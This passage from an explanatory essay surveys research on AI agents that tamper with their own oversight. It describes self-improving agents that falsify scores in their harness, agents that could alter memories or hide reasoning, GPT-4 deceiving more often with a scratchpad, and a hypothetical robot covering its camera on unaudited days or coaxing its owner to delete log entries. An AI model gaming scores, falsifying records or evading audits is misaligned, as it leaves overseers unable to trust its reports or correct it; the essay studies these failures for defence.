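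A log of reasoning is also limited by what the agent writes down. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. One alternative is to look for signs of cheating that don't depend on what the agent admits. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang et al. (2026) measure how early in its reasoning a model could already get a high reward, because a model that takes a shortcut needs little of the reasoning it writes down. In both mathematics and programming, their method beat a strong monitor that read the reasoning.

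### Agents that edit their own software

Audits of real records give some idea of how much tampering occurs. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines systems that repeatedly rewrite their own harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools, memory and tests. Each round, the system proposes changes, runs the new version on some tasks, scores it and decides whether to keep it. An edit can therefore raise the score without improving the agent. In one example, two lines in an otherwise harmless change replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the program saves it.

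Wang and colleagues classify each bad edit by where it acts and which obligation it breaks. An edit can act on how the system runs a version, scores it, selects it, records it or passes it on to later rounds. There are seven obligations. The measurement must support the conclusion, and the record must match what happened. The edit must follow the required procedure and stay within its permissions. Protected files must be intact, each result must be attributed to its true source, and every required item must be present. The false 1.0 acts on recording and breaks the obligation that the record match what happened.

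Researchers tested which auditors were reliable by having GPT-5.6 Sol plant bad edits in real changes, each paired with a harmless edit in the same place. They then chose a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to read published records from four self-improving systems and from ScientistOne, a research agent that edits its workspace but not its harness.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Notable concentration |
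|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Running versions (42%) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Scoring (59%) |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Running versions (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Scoring (38%) |

These rates are based on Luna's flags, which are sometimes wrong. In the planted test, Luna found 75% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If a change contained ten harmless edits and Luna's errors were independent, it would flag at least one of them 48% of the time. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of its findings by hand, and AFlow's low rate suggests that Luna doesn't flag everything, but the highest rates could still be well above the true ones. The definition also covers careless changes, because an edit counts regardless of intent or whether it helped the agent. Not all of the flagged edits are wireheading,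 although those that falsify scores or records come close.

The edits' persistence is perhaps more worrying than their number. The final best agents from HyperAgents had an average of 5.2 findings in their ancestry, and those from DGM had 3.5. Some dated from the first ten rounds and lasted through 80 to 100 rounds of selection. Deleting a bad edit from the latest version wouldn't be enough, because its false score may have decided which earlier versions survived. With a complete log, engineers could go back to the round where the edit appeared, recompute the scores and repeat the selection from there. ADAS's published records don't identify which version each new one came from, so nobody could trace how long its bad edits lasted.

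### Memories that the agent can't edit

Many agents also keep records for their own use. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, discusses an agent's memory of events it took part in and proposes four principles for it:

1. People can interpret the memories.
2. Users can add or delete memories.
3. Users can isolate the memories and detach them from the rest of the system.
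4. The agent can't edit its memories.

DeChant's fourth principle, that an agent should not edit a memory once it has been created, is the one that bears on wireheading. He imagines an agent whose reward depends on performance it reports from memory. Such an agent might find that it earns more by altering the memory of its actions than by changing the actions. He accepts that a system has to edit a memory while creating it, so the principle forbids only later tampering. Like a hash chain, it does not protect the record while it is being written. DeChant is arguing for research and does not present a tested design.

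Accurate memories also create risks. An agent with a good memory could learn when safety audits usually happen, or track what it has told people to keep its lies consistent. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to do something illegal, deceived people about three times as often when it had a place to write notes. This is a reason to keep the overseer's log separate from the memory the agent uses. He thinks this separation should be feasible because information about an agent's past isn't available anywhere else.

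This difference could decide whether the robot is deterred. If the owner reads only Friday's log entries each week and the robot knows it, the robot can safely cover its camera from Monday to Thursday. If she instead reads the entries for two randomly chosen weekdays each week, and always notices when the camera was covered on those days, the robot's risk of being caught is 0.4 every weekday, above the threshold of 0.29.

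### Deleting, storing and reading

DeChant admits that his second and fourth principles are in some tension. He wants users to have complete control over what an agent remembers, for safety as well as privacy. One family member could use a household robot's memories to spy on another, a company could sell them, and a government could use them as evidence of forbidden opinions. A log that nobody can alter keeps these memories indefinitely, including pictures of guests who never agreed to be recorded.

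Encryption can ease the conflict between deleting entries and keeping the log verifiable. The logger encrypts each entry with a separate key, hashes the encrypted version into the chain and stores the keys elsewhere. If the owner destroys an entry's key, nobody can read that entry again, but every chain value still checks out. The keys must be independent. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, anyone with the starting key can calculate all the later ones, including any that were destroyed. The log should also record who asked for each deletion and when.

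That doesn't stop an agent from exploiting the owner's power to delete entries. The robot might log in to her account, or suggest that she erase Wednesday's entries because her sister was staying. Its incentives then depend on how the auditor scores the missing steps. If they earn full reward, the robot gains by getting the evidence erased. If they earn nothing, it loses reward whenever she deletes something for her own reasons, so it has a motive to talk her out of it. Delaying deletions until after the audit avoids much of this problem, but once the entries are gone, nobody can recompute their rewards or use them to answer new questions.

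The cryptography adds little delay. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking an agent's actions before they run and producing tamper-evident records added less than ten milliseconds. Storage is a bigger burden. A robot that saves a 200-kilobyte picture every second fills about 17 gigabytes a day, or over 6 terabytes a year. The owner could keep only the hashes and a sample of the pictures, but then she could verify a discarded picture only if somebody else had kept a copy.

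Reading the logs is usually the largest expense. OpenAI considers it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review 10,000 lines of complex code by hand. Programs can do more of the reading, but the better ones cost more. In the harness study, one pass through the test of locating bad edits cost about $8 with Luna and $244 with Sol. Sol found 87% of the bad edits, compared with Luna's 75%, but raised more false alarms. A small model trained for the job cost under $4 and found 83%, but it also flagged 81% of the harmless edits, so somebody would still have had to read nearly everything.

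An owner can read fewer logs if she punishes tampering more heavily. Suppose she reads one day's log in ten and always spots the cloth when she does. If she only cancels the reward, covering the camera is still worth 15.3 points, compared with 12 for cleaning. To deter the robot, she would have to deduct more than 33 further points each time she caught it. A penalty that size makes a wrongful accusation much more harmful and gives the robot a far stronger reason to interfere with whoever reads the log.
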